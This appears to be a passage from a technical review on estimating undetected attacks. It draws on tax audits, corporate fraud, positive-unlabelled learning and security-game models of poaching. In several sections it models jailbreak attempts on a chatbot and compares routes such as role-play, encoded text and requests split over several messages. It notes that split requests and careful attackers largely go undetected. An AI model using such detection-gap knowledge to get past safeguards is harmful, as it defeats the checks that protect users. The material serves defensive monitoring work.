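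The average examiner detected about half of the evasion. To estimate total evasion, Feinstein multiplied the detected amount by 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985, with 90% confidence intervals of roughly 1.6 to 2.4. Differences between examiners explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between taxpayers did.

The total has some independent support. The IRS had calculated its own multipliers from other evidence, mainly the 1976 study in which examiners reviewed returns again with extra records. The IRS estimated unreported tax for 1987 at $84.9 billion, and Feinstein estimated it at $83.7 billion. However, part of each figure covers corporations and people who filed no return, and Feinstein used the IRS numbers for that part.

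Less reassuringly, a more detailed version of Feinstein's model estimated that hidden income was easier to detect than exaggerated deductions. Tax experts generally believe the opposite, because deductions leave a paper trail. The estimated detection rate of the best examiners also varied from about 75% to over 90% between versions of the model. Since the data determine only the ratios between examiners' detection rates, lowering the best rate from 90% to 75% lowers all the others in proportion and raises estimated evasion by a fifth.

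### Corporate fraud after the collapse of Arthur Andersen

Dyck and colleagues used a sudden increase in scrutiny to estimate what share of fraud is detected, which comparisons between inspectors can't establish. Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies, including the energy company Enron. After Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) had reason to look for similar fraud at those companies.

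The study compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other firms, all with assets above $750 million. It counts only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and were discovered between then and the end of 2003. Nobody committing those frauds could have anticipated the extra scrutiny, so it could not have deterred them.

The calculation relies on two assumptions. The first is that Andersen's clients had been no more or less likely to commit fraud than other firms. The second is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. If both hold, then

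normal detection probability = share of other firms exposed / share of former Andersen clients exposed

A restatement is a company's correction of accounts that broke accounting rules. The published figures imply that restatements exposed about 51 of the former Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 of the other firms (4.9%). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detection probability of 34%. Three other measures gave 29% for frauds that auditors revealed, 47% for all securities fraud that led to class actions, and 52% for enforcement cases by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator.

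The best estimate, 33% (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%), combines restatements with frauds exposed by auditors. Dyck and colleagues preferred these two measures because new auditors were well placed to find such misconduct, but would be less likely to discover, for instance, price fixing, which can also lead to a securities suit. Most of the evidence comes from restatements, since auditors exposed only 21 frauds, about 7 of them at former Andersen clients.

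If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, the true detection probability is lower than the estimated 33%. For example, if it exposed only 80% of them, the true probability is 26%. Dyck and colleagues therefore describe 33% as an upper bound on detection and their estimate of hidden fraud as a lower bound. In an average year, about 3.4% of large firms were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives their estimate that 10% of large firms commit securities fraud each year, whether or not it is detected. The frauds that came to light are alleged, because the companies settled out of court.

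The bound still depends on the first assumption. If Andersen's clients had been 1.5 times as likely to commit fraud as other firms, a detection probability of 50% would produce the same data. Dyck and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that Andersen's clients were worse on eight measures of fraud or its warning signs for 1998 to 2000. Restatements were slightly more common among Andersen's clients, at 16.4% of firms against 13.7%. This difference could easily be chance, but if it was real, the estimated detection probability for restatements rises from 34% to about 40%. Dyck and colleagues also compared the fraud detected in the two groups for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded. They found no significant difference, which supports the idea that scrutiny caused the earlier gap.

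### Learning from positive and unlabelled cases

In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) examined the effect of training an ordinary classifier to distinguish labelled positive cases from all other cases, which include unlabelled positives. For a defender, the labelled cases are the detected attempts that remain after reviewers have removed false alarms.

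Such a classifier estimates *g*(*x*), the probability that the defender detects an attempt in a conversation with features *x*. The defender wants *f*(*x*), the probability that the conversation is an attempt. If every attempt has the same chance *c* of detection, whatever its features, then *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) × *c*, and therefore

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) / *c*

If the classifier predicts a 6% chance of detection and *c* is 30%, the conversation has a 20% chance of being an attempt. This is the two-equation model with a constant in place of *G*.

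Once the defender knows that a conversation went undetected, the chance that it was an attempt falls. Elkan and Noto's formula for it is

*w*(*x*) = [(1 − *c*)/*c*] × [*g*(*x*)/(1 − *g*(*x*))]

which gives 15% here. EM's expectation step makes the same calculation. In the occupancy example, *c* is the 65.7% chance that three visits find an attack and *g* is the 26.3% of sites with a find, and the formula gives the same 18.6%.

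Elkan and Noto estimate *c* by averaging *g*(*x*) over labelled cases held out of training. In a simulation with 500 positive and 1,000 negative cases, where *c* was 20%, this gave an estimate of 19.3% from only 20 labelled cases. However, their proof relies on the assumption that any case with the same features as a labelled case is positive. This is often false for a chatbot, where a student and an attacker may type the same question. If half of the conversations that look like detected attempts are innocent, *g*(*x*) is half of *c*, so the method halves the estimated detection probability and doubles the estimated number of attempts. A defender can avoid this error by measuring *c* separately, with a random audit or seeded attempts.

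The labelled and unlabelled cases must also come from the same log. If a team trains its classifier on labelled jailbreaks from a public website and a separate unlabelled sample of its own traffic, the number of labelled cases reflects only how many the team collected. Elkan and Noto point out that prevalence is not identifiable from such data.

Dividing by a constant fails when careful attackers are harder to detect. Suppose the 100 careless attempts each have a 60% chance of detection, the 100 careful ones each have a 5% chance, and each group is hidden among 900 innocent conversations with the same features. The average detection probability across the 200 attempts is 32.5%.

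| Features | Conversations | Attempts | Detected | *g*(*x*) | *g*(*x*) / 32.5% | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 6% | 18.5% | 10% |
| Careful | 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 10% |

The total of 200 is correct only because the example uses the true average for *c*. The estimated rate for careful-looking conversations is less than a sixth of the real one. Most detected attempts are careless, so if the defender estimated *c* from detected attempts, the total would be wrong too, even if attempts never resembled innocent conversations.

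Elkan and Noto note that anyone who only wants to rank cases by risk can use *g*(*x*) directly, because dividing by a constant doesn't change the order. Unequal detection undermines this use as well. If the careful-looking group contained 200 attempts instead of 100, the defender would detect 10, and the group would still rank far below the careless-looking one. A team that used the ranking to choose cases for review would keep finding careless attempts and train the next classifier on them.

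Replacing *c* with a detection probability *e*(*x*) that varies with the features would correct the estimates in the table, since 6%/60% and 0.5%/5% are both 10%. But *e*(*x*) and *f*(*x*) then depend on the same features, which is the same difficulty as with the remote squares. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (2025) notes that existing methods either need estimates of *e*(*x*) or make overly restrictive assumptions about how cases come to be labelled. It proposes a more general assumption, but a defender would still need reason to believe it applies to attackers.

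### Which sources of identification deserve most trust

Repeated inspections come first, because the defender can arrange them and use the results to partly test the model. But the inspections must be able to miss attacks independently of one another. If a company runs the same deterministic classifier three times on a stored conversation, it will get three detections or none, and the occupancy model will estimate that detection is perfect. Reviewers working independently provide better evidence, but they may still overlook the same subtle attempts.

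The next method uses a known change in scrutiny to estimate the number of attempts. It requires comparable groups and some knowledge of the level of detection, not just how many times higher it became. If the detection probability doubles and detections rise from 40 to 80, there could have been 400 attempts, with detection rising from 10% to 20%, or 100, with detection rising from 40% to 80%. But if the defender knows that the probability rose by 20 percentage points and detections rose from 40 to 60, the extra 20 detections are a fifth of all attempts, so there were 100. Dyck and colleagues set the level by assuming that scrutiny of Andersen's clients exposed all fraud. A company could improve on their comparison by randomly choosing which accounts receive closer review, which would remove doubt about whether the two groups were alike.

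A variable that affects only detection is less informative. It can show that detection is twice as likely under one condition as under another, as with the two tax examiners, but estimating the actual probabilities requires a condition under which detection is almost certain. It is also hard to rule out a connection between the variable and attacks. Air temperature is a good candidate in the frog survey, because a warm evening may make frogs call but does not affect whether they live in the pond. Patrol effort is less convincing, because rangers may walk further where they expect snares. Xu and colleagues found that the share of squares with detected poaching rises with patrol effort, which could reflect better detection, well-chosen patrol routes or both. Patrols may also deter poachers, so in the model by Kong and colleagues, this month's patrol distance affects detection and last month's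 affects poaching. The poaching model CAPTURE also treats attack and detection as separate layers.

Functional form, meaning the assumed shape of the curves for *F* and *G*, is the weakest source. Feinstein showed that the data cannot determine the absolute levels when both curves are exponential, and that this is the only such case among standard parametric forms. With any other pair of curves, the software will produce an estimate of the level, but it may depend entirely on the choice of curve. Suppose the share of cases with a detected attack rises with some risk factor and levels off at 30%. A logistic curve for *F* goes up to 100%, so the estimated detection rate is 30%. But the records would look the same if attacks levelled off at 60% and the defender detected half of them.

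Even this weak evidence nearly disappears when attacks are rare. Below a probability of 1 in 1,000, a logistic curve differs from an exponential one by less than 0.1%, so a logistic model of attacks is almost indistinguishable from an exponential model, for which identification fails. The estimated number of attacks then depends on the assumed shape of the detection curve. A defender can test for this by refitting the model with a different detection curve that matches the records equally well. If the estimate changes from 500 to 5,000 attacks, the data did not determine it.

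## Modelling how attackers choose between routes

The two-equation model treats each item separately. But if attackers can choose among several routes, watching one more closely may send attempts to another. A model of this choice can help a defender estimate how attempts divide among routes and predict how that division will change. Most such models come from research on security games.

### The perfectly rational attacker

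In a Stackelberg security game, a defender spreads a few guards over many targets at random. The attacker knows how often guards visit each target, but not where they are today. Let *x*ᵢ be the coverage of route *i*, which here means the chance that a guard is present. The attacker gains a reward *R*ᵢ if there is no guard and suffers a penalty *P*ᵢ, a negative number, if there is one. The expected payoff is

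*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ*P*ᵢ + (1 − *x*ᵢ)*R*ᵢ

A perfectly rational attacker always takes the route with the highest expected payoff. If one route is worth 3.0 and another 2.9, every attacker takes the first, and an attack on the second has probability zero under this model. So if attackers with the same payoffs are recorded using different routes, the model is wrong, unless the routes were exactly tied.

The model might still be good enough for planning a defence. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, tested this with an online game based on the terminals of Los Angeles airport, with eight targets and three guards. They compared a defence designed for perfectly rational attackers with one that allowed for attackers' errors. The attackers were current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, and each result averages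 the decisions of 27 of them. The defence that allowed for errors did better with all 22 sets of payoffs, and the difference was statistically significant in 19.

### Quantal response

Quantal response assumes that attackers choose better routes more often, but not always. In its usual form, the logit, the probability of choosing route *i* is

*q*ᵢ = exp(*λU*ᵢ) / sum of exp(*λU*ⱼ) over all routes

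The parameter *λ* measures how strongly attackers respond to differences in payoff. The table shows their choices among three routes with payoffs of 1, 2 and 3.

| *λ* | Payoff 1 | Payoff 2 | Payoff 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

At *λ* = 0, attackers ignore payoffs and choose at random. As *λ* goes to infinity, they all take the best route, so perfect rationality is a limiting case. Routes with equal payoffs get equal shares at every *λ*.

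McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought this idea into game theory. In their equilibrium, each player makes errors of this kind and assumes that the others do too. They fitted the model to several sets of experimental data by maximum likelihood. In a security game, only the attacker's errors need to be modelled, because the defender commits to a coverage plan in advance.

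Nguyen and colleagues fitted plain quantal response to their games and estimated *λ* at 0.91 for the intelligence experts and 0.77 for people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. With these values, a route worth one point more than another attracts 2.5 times as many experts, or 2.2 times as many online workers. *λ* depends on the units of payoff, so a defender can't use these values for payoffs measured in different units.

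A good fit is weak evidence for quantal response in its most general form. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that this form can fit any pattern of behaviour in any game of the standard type unless researchers add further assumptions. The logit with a single *λ* is much more restrictive and often fails to fit observed behaviour.

### Subjective utility quantal response

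Plain quantal response assumes that attackers' choices depend on correctly calculated expected payoffs. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the expected payoff with a weighted sum of what the attacker sees:

*U*ᵢ = *w*₁*x*ᵢ + *w*₂*R*ᵢ + *w*₃*P*ᵢ

Subjective utility quantal response (SUQR) puts this sum into the logit formula. The data determine only the product of *λ* and the weights, so researchers set *λ* to 1. Adding a probability to a reward makes little sense as a calculation of expected value, but people may use simple rules of thumb that resemble such a sum.

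Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights from 33 people who played 10 games, and later repeated the exercise with other players and a larger game.

| Players and game | Coverage weight | Reward weight | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | −9.85 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | −11.0 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Online workers, 24 targets | −15.29 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

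With the weights in the first row, ten percentage points of extra coverage multiply the odds that an attacker chooses a route over any other by exp(−0.985), or 0.37. The reward would have to rise by about 2.7 points to compensate. With the weights in the last row, the same extra coverage multiplies the odds by 0.22. The weights have the same signs in all three rows, but a defender who used weights estimated from a different population or game could badly misjudge how attackers would respond.

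The researchers then checked the first set of weights on 100 new sets of payoffs. SUQR showed no statistically significant misfit in 51% of them, compared with 8% for plain quantal response. Adding the defender's own rewards and penalties to the sum lowered SUQR's figure to 44%. A correct model would pass about 95% of such tests, so SUQR still describes about half of the games wrongly. Abbasi, Short and colleagues (2015) also found that SUQR significantly outperformed plain quantal response in *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*.

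It's less clear how much a defender gains by modelling attackers at all. A rival method called MATCH limits the defender's loss if attackers depart from their best choice, without predicting what they will choose. Against online workers, Nguyen and colleagues' SUQR-based defence did significantly better than MATCH with 13 of the 22 sets of payoffs and significantly worse with one. Against the experts, its lead was only 6 to 3, though it still used weights from the online workers. When the researchers built SUQR's weighted sum into MATCH and tuned its main setting, the SUQR-based defence's lead against online workers fell to 5 to 3. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from a better description of what attackers want.

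### Repeated play

*A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) tested the models over five rounds. Online workers played poachers who each placed a snare in one of 25 cells on a park map, while nine rangers guarded one cell each. About 38 players per experiment completed all five rounds, which took around two weeks. The researchers had no data for the first round, so they used a maximin defence, which makes the worst possible outcome as good as it can be and needs no model of the attackers. After each round, they refitted the model they were testing and recalculated the rangers' coverage.

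Standard SUQR went wrong after the first round. The fitted coverage weight was +2.9 in one park layout and +1.4 in another, as if rangers attracted poachers, although the players had avoided heavily guarded cells. Kar and colleagues suggested that people don't perceive probabilities linearly. They replaced coverage *x* in the weighted sum with

*f*(*x*) = *δx*^*γ* / [*δx*^*γ* + (1 − *x*)^*γ*]

where *δ* and *γ* control the height and shape of the curve. The fitted curves were S-shaped, meaning that players treated low and medium coverage as lower than it was and high coverage as higher. The coverage weight then became negative, as expected. Prospect theory, the best-known account of how people judge risk, predicts the opposite distortion.

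Even with this repair, SUQR performed badly at first. In one layout, its second-round defence gave the defender a payoff of −5.26, while maximin gave −0.18. Kar and colleagues attributed such losses to the data, in which players had faced only a few different levels of coverage. SUQR improved in later rounds, but in the other layout its cumulative payoff overtook maximin's only after all five rounds.

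The players also learned from experience. After a successful attack, 75% chose a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52% after a failed one. Kar and colleagues built a model called SHARP that raises or lowers a cell's utility according to past successes and failures, and gives these adjustments less weight in early rounds. It did better than the other models in every round after the first.

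### Fitting the weights by maximum likelihood

Suppose the defender has seen *N*ᵢ attacks on route *i* and *N* in total, all under the same coverage. The log-likelihood is

sum of *N*ᵢ*U*ᵢ − *N* × log(sum of exp(*U*ⱼ))

If coverage differed between periods, the defender writes one such expression for each period and adds them up. The sum is concave, so a standard optimiser can't get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one. At the maximum, the average coverage of the routes that attackers chose equals the average that the model predicts, and the same is true of rewards and penalties.

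For example, suppose two routes have the same reward and penalty but coverage of 20% and 50%, and they receive 80 and 20 attacks. The log of the ratio between the shares equals the difference in utility, so

*w*₁ = log(80/20) / (0.2 − 0.5) = −4.6

The 95% interval is about −6.3 to −3.0.

Fitting three weights requires more varied data than three routes under constant coverage, which provide only two independent ratios. The weights are also hard to separate if the defender always guards the most rewarding routes most heavily, because coverage and reward then rise together and many pairs of weights fit almost equally well. This may have contributed to the negative reward weights in Kar and colleagues' first round, which would mean that poachers preferred cells with less to gain.

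### Correcting for imperfect detection

The experimenters recorded every attack, but a defender usually has only the detected ones. Let *p*ᵢ be the detection probability on route *i*. The route's share of detected attempts is then

detected share = *q*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / sum of *q*ⱼ*p*ⱼ

Under the logit, *q*ᵢ is proportional to exp(*U*ᵢ), and *p*ᵢ is the same as exp(log *p*ᵢ). Multiplying them adds the exponents:

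detected share = exp(*U*ᵢ + log *p*ᵢ) / sum of exp(*U*ⱼ + log *p*ⱼ)

Detected attempts therefore follow the same choice model as all attempts, except that each route's utility has log *p*ᵢ added to it. This term is an offset, a known quantity whose weight is fixed at 1. The defender includes it when fitting the model, then drops it to estimate each route's share of all attempts. Without the offset, the model would underestimate how often attackers choose routes where attempts are hard to detect.

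Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on a chatbot by three routes.

| Route | True share | Detection probability | Detected attempts | Share of detected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 20% | 60% | 120 | 60% |
| Encoded text | 30% | 20% | 60 | 30% |
| Request split over several messages | 50% | 4% | 20 | 10% |

The detected shares rank the routes in reverse order. Based on those shares, the utility of splitting relative to role-play appears to be log(20/120), or −1.79. Subtracting the difference between the two offsets, which is log(0.04/0.60), or −2.71, gives the correct value of log(50/20), or +0.92.

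With only three routes, the defender could divide each count by its detection probability and get 200, 300 and 500 attempts. The offset is more useful when there are many routes or periods with only a few detections each, because a model with a few weights can pool the detections across them. The offset also lets the defender predict choices under coverage that attackers haven't yet faced.

The defender needs only the ratios between detection probabilities to estimate the shares. If the true probabilities were 30%, 10% and 2%, the log would contain half as many detections, but the corrected shares would still be 20%, 30% and 50%. The defender needs the actual probabilities only to estimate the number of attempts.

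Small detection probabilities are hard to measure accurately. If the defender seeds 100 split requests and detects 4, the 95% interval for the detection probability runs from 1.1% to 9.9%. The 20 real detections could then represent about 200 to 1,800 attempts, or 29% to 78% of the total, even before allowing for chance variation in the number of real detections. The defender would need about 600 seeded requests to reduce the relative standard error of the estimated detection probability to 20%.

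### Coverage that both deters and detects

A defender who doesn't know the detection probabilities *p*ᵢ may still be able to estimate how attackers respond to coverage. Suppose each route's utility includes its own constant *c*ᵢ. The data then determine only the sum *c*ᵢ + log *p*ᵢ, but the defender can estimate the coverage weight from how each route's share of detected attempts changes over time. If each *p*ᵢ stays constant, it has no effect on those changes.

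Coverage often breaks this condition, because patrols that deter attackers also detect a larger share of attacks. Suppose the defender doubles the patrols on a route and detections stay at 40 a month. The extra patrols may have achieved nothing, leaving attempts at 200 a month and the detection rate at 20%. Alternatively, they may have worked very well, cutting attempts from 200 to 100 while doubling the detection rate to 40%.

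The algebra shows when the two effects are completely inseparable. If log *p*ᵢ = *a* + *bx*ᵢ, the exponent for detected attempts contains

*w*₁*x*ᵢ + *bx*ᵢ = (*w*₁ + *b*)*x*ᵢ

so the data determine only *w*₁ + *b*. If the true coverage weight is −9.85 and *b* is 9.85, the fitted weight is zero, and attackers appear to ignore patrols. If *b* is larger, patrols appear to attract them. With another detection curve, such as one in which detection is proportional to coverage, software can separate the effects, but only by relying on the assumed shape of the curve.

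Planting test attempts at each level of coverage would directly measure how coverage affects detection. Another solution is to use differences in timing, as Kong and colleagues did with the previous and current months' patrols.

Randomised patrols provide further evidence. Attackers may learn how often rangers visit a route, but if the defender draws each day's patrols at random, attackers can't know how heavily the route will be patrolled that day. The difference in detected attacks between heavily and lightly patrolled days on the same route then reflects detection alone. This comparison gives only relative detection probabilities, but these are enough for the offset if patrols improve detection by the same proportion on every route. The method works best for attacks that last no longer than a day, since a snare that rangers miss today may still be there tomorrow.

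### Attackers of different types

SUQR gives all attackers the same weights, so it can fit the data perfectly and still predict badly when payoffs change. Suppose half of the attackers choose between two routes at random and the other half always take the better one. The better route then receives 75% of attempts, and a logit with odds of 3 to 1 fits exactly. If the payoff difference doubles, the logit predicts odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, but the true share remains 75%.

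In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer developed logit models in which players differ in how strongly they respond to payoffs. In security games, Bayesian SUQR estimates a separate set of weights for each attack, while robust SUQR plans for whichever of the estimated types would do the most damage. Bayesian SUQR performed worst of all the models in Kar and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that a single attack provides very little information about three or more weights.

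A mix of attacker types can also make the offset wrong. Suppose the 100 careless and 100 careful attempts of the earlier example, of which the defender detects 32.5%, all use one route. If the careful attackers then move elsewhere, detections fall only from 65 to 60, so the detection probability on the route rises to 60% even though the detector hasn't changed. A defender who still used 32.5% would estimate about 185 attempts when there were 100.

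### The option of not attacking

Most of these models assume that everyone attacks something. In *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Sinha, Kar and Tambe, 2015), for example, each attacker picks exactly one target, so the shares always add up to 100%. In such a model, better coverage can move attacks around but never prevent them. If the defender makes every route less attractive by the same amount, the predicted shares don't change.

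Adding "no attack" as another option, with a utility of zero, allows for deterrence:

share of potential attackers who choose route *i* = exp(*U*ᵢ) / [1 + sum of exp(*U*ⱼ)]

Nobody knows how many potential attackers there are. The table shows three possibilities that would each produce 1,000 attempts today, and what would happen in each case if extra coverage halved exp(*U*ᵢ) for every route.

| Potential attackers | Attempts today | Attempts after extra coverage |
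|---|---|---|
| 1,000, all of whom must attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 667 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 526 |

If coverage never changes, even a complete list of attacks would fit all three rows. To tell the rows apart, the defender has to observe how the total number of attacks changes after a general change in coverage, and correct that total for any change in detection.

### What happens when a route disappears

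The logit implies that removing one route leaves the ratios among the others unchanged, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the defender in the three-route example blocks split requests completely. Role-play and encoding had 200 and 300 attempts, so the logit predicts that the 500 displaced attempts will divide between them in the same ratio, bringing the totals to 400 and 600. But if people who split requests see encoding as the closest substitute, they may all switch to it, bringing the totals to 200 and 800.

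The defender can test this assumption without knowing the detection probabilities, as long as those probabilities stay the same. Before the change, the log contained 120 role-play detections and 60 encoding detections, a ratio of 2 to 1. If the assumption holds, the ratio will still be 2 to 1 afterwards. If everyone who switches routes moves to encoding, the log will contain 120 role-play detections and 160 encoding detections.

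Near-identical routes cause the same trouble. If two equally attractive routes each get half of all attempts, adding an exact copy of one should leave the other with about half, but the logit predicts a third for each. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, face this problem in a simulated computer network, where several machines are replicas with the same flaw. They suggest a nested logit, which puts similar routes into groups. The weight of a group is

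(sum of exp(*U*ᵢ/*μ*) over its routes)^*μ*

and attackers choose within the group in proportion to exp(*U*ᵢ/*μ*). When *μ* is 1, this is the ordinary logit. As *μ* approaches zero, a group of exact copies counts as a single route. Estimating *μ* requires records from periods when the available routes or their attractiveness differed. In an ordinary logit, the defender's decision to count two similar jailbreaks as one route or two can change the predictions.

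### How much data the models need

Sinha and colleagues calculated how the number of attacks needed to learn a choice model grows with the number of routes, *T*. It grows like log *T* for standard SUQR and like *T* log *T* for a generalised version that gives each route its own constant. Going from 10 routes to 20 multiplies log *T* by 1.3 and *T* log *T* by 2.6. In both cases, halving the permitted prediction error takes roughly four times as many attacks. The constants in the proof are too large for these results to be used as practical sample sizes.

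Sinha and colleagues also studied a flexible model that assumes only that choices change smoothly with coverage. The amount of data it needs grows faster than exponentially with the number of routes. SUQR predicted better than the flexible model on data from Kar and colleagues' experiments, which had 16 coverage plans and about 40 attacks against each, but worse on poaching records from Uganda.

Collecting data on more attacks doesn't help much if coverage never varies. Sinha and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every attack responds to the same coverage plan. A model fitted to those attacks may predict attacks under that plan almost perfectly, yet be useless for choosing a better plan. They recommend collecting data on attacks against many different plans rather than on many attacks against a few plans.

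*Three Strategies to Success* (Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues, 2016) proves that three plans can be enough. In its model, each route has its own constant *c*ᵢ and its own response *w*ᵢ to coverage *x*ᵢ, so its utility is *U*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ. Under any one plan, the log of the ratio between two routes' shares equals the difference between their utilities. With *n* routes, each plan therefore provides *n* − 1 equations. There are 2*n* − 1 unknowns, because only differences in utility matter, so one constant can be set to zero. Two plans provide 2*n* − 2 equations, which is one too few, while three provide enough.

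The three plans must differ in their coverage of every route, and the changes in coverage on different routes mustn't all be proportional to one another. In Haghtalab and colleagues' formula for a sufficient sample, halving every difference in coverage between the plans multiplies the number of attacks by 64.

Their proof assumes that attackers don't adapt and that the defender sees every attack. A defender who knows the detection probabilities can subtract the offsets from the log ratios, but will need more data. The sample size in the formula is inversely proportional to the smallest share of attempts that any route receives. In the three-route example, the smallest true share is 20%, but the smallest detected share is 10%, so the defender needs twice as many detected attempts as a defender who sees everything. Only a fifth of attempts are detected, so the defender has to wait for ten times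 as many attempts in total.

### What a wrong model of rationality costs

Rahman and colleagues simulated a defender who places decoys among the 8 or 16 machines of a network. They compared a defence designed for a perfectly rational attacker with defences designed for quantal attackers, pairing each of six assumed values of *λ* with each of six true values, all between 0.5 and 50. They did this for two networks and two systems for scoring the severity of software flaws, making 144 comparisons in total. The quantal defence did better in all of them, even when its assumed *λ* was a hundred times too high or too low.

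The quantal defence's advantage comes mainly from ties. The perfect-rationality calculation makes several machines equally attractive to the attacker, then assumes the attacker will choose the one that is best for the defender. A quantal attacker divides attacks evenly among them. In the 16-machine network with the newer severity scores, the quantal defence was ahead by only 0.03 to 0.49 points on a loss of about 77. With the older scores, the perfect-rationality calculation predicted a loss of 63 points, but the simulated loss was about 80.

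Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 46% to 175% across 25 other settings of the game. These percentages are hard to reconcile with a margin of less than 1% in the first of those two games, and the researchers call the absolute margins modest. The quantal defence also lost slightly, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, to simulated attackers who aimed most or all of their attacks at the best target.

All of these attackers were simulated, and the defender knew their payoffs exactly. Kar and colleagues' experiment with human players revealed a more damaging mistake. The second-round payoff of −5.26 came from a model that already allowed for errors, but whose weights were estimated from too few levels of coverage. Until a defender has seen how attackers respond to varied coverage, a maximin defence may be safer than one based on any fitted choice model.

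## What studies of wildlife poaching found

Security-game researchers first worked on terrorism, where real attacks are too rare to test a model of attackers' choices. Poaching is far more common. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that rangers in Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park remove more than a thousand snares a year. The rangers record their finds and routes in a database called SMART, which more than 800 protected areas use.

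Rangers miss many hidden snares, but GPS tracks show roughly how far they walked in each square kilometre, so researchers know where patrols found nothing and how hard they looked. Xu and colleagues explain that this measure of effort is imperfect because rangers typically record their position only once every 30 minutes and don't log lunch breaks or time spent setting up camp. Finds are uncommon. In six years of records, each covering one patrolled square kilometre over three months, rangers found poaching in 14.3% of records from Murchison Falls and 4.7% from Queen Elizabeth National Park, both in Uganda. In Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, where rangers travel by motorbike, the figure was 0.36%.

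### CAPTURE's two equations

Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *CAPTURE*, modelled poaching in Queen Elizabeth National Park with one equation for attacks and another for detection. The attack equation is

log odds of an attack = *λ*₁ × past attack + *λ*₂ × patrol coverage + weighted sum of features + constant

The past-attack term is 1 if poachers attacked the cell in the previous period and 0 if they didn't. The seven features are animal density, habitat, slope, plant growth, and the distances to roads, rivers and villages.

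In one fitted version, past attacks had a weight of 4.27 and coverage had a weight of −1.40. With these weights, if a cell has a 5% chance of attack when poachers left it alone in the previous period, it has a 79% chance when they attacked it. Raising coverage by 50 percentage points would halve the odds of an attack.

The detection equation is

P(find, given an attack) = patrol coverage × P(find, given an attack and a patrol)

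The last factor is a logistic function of the same seven features. If rangers have a 50% chance of visiting an attacked cell and find signs of poaching on 40% of those visits, the detection probability is 20%. CAPTURE assumes no false positives, so every recorded sign of poaching counts as a real attack.

Nguyen and colleagues fitted both equations with the expectation–maximisation algorithm. It estimates the chance that poachers attacked a cell in a period with no finds, partly from finds there in earlier and later periods, because attacks tend to recur. It then updates the detection weights and the attack weights in turn, which reduced the average fitting time from 1,419 minutes to 333. The researchers ran it from 20 starting points because a single run may miss the best solution.

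Coverage and all seven features appear in both equations, which Feinstein avoided in his tax models. If attacks persist from one period to the next, successive patrols of a cell can still separate attacks from detection, somewhat as repeated visits would. Otherwise, the separation depends on the assumed shape of the curves.

CAPTURE gives each cell its own probability of attack, so it doesn't need the number of poachers, whereas SUQR divides a known number of attacks among the cells. But in CAPTURE, extra patrols in one cell can never raise the predicted risk in another, so it can't represent poachers who move elsewhere to avoid patrols.

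### How well CAPTURE predicted rangers' finds

The data covered 2003 to 2014 and more than 2,500 cells of one square kilometre. Nguyen and colleagues fitted separate models for each of the four seasons, and for poaching of commercial animals, such as elephants, hippos and buffalo, and of other animals. They trained the models on four years of data and tested them on the fifth, then moved the window forward a year at a time, which gave eight test years.

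The studies measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen cell with a find higher than a randomly chosen cell without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | AUC, commercial animals | AUC, other animals |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTURE | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| CAPTURE without its time component | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Support vector machine, a standard classifier | 0.59 | 0.51 |
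| SUQR | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The time component, which links each attack to past ones, accounts for only 0.03 to 0.04 of CAPTURE's lead over SUQR. The rest could come from the detection equation, the larger set of features or both.

AUC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities. Halving every probability would halve the estimated number of attacks but leave the AUC unchanged. CAPTURE's result is therefore evidence that it can rank cells, but not that it can estimate how much poaching there is.

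Gholami and Ford (2017), in *Taking It for a Test Drive*, objected that CAPTURE's attack equation uses the current year's patrol effort, which nobody knows when making a forecast. A park could enter its planned patrol effort instead, but testing the model with actual patrol effort makes prediction easier, because rangers find more snares where they spend more time looking.

### Decision trees and the problem of missed snares

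In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, Kar, Ford and colleagues (2017) compared 41 models on two years of data from Queen Elizabeth National Park. Their own system, INTERCEPT, was simpler than CAPTURE. It combined decision trees, which classify cells through a series of tests on their features. Although they assumed that rangers detected all poaching in the cells they patrolled, Xu and colleagues report that INTERCEPT ran faster and performed better than CAPTURE.

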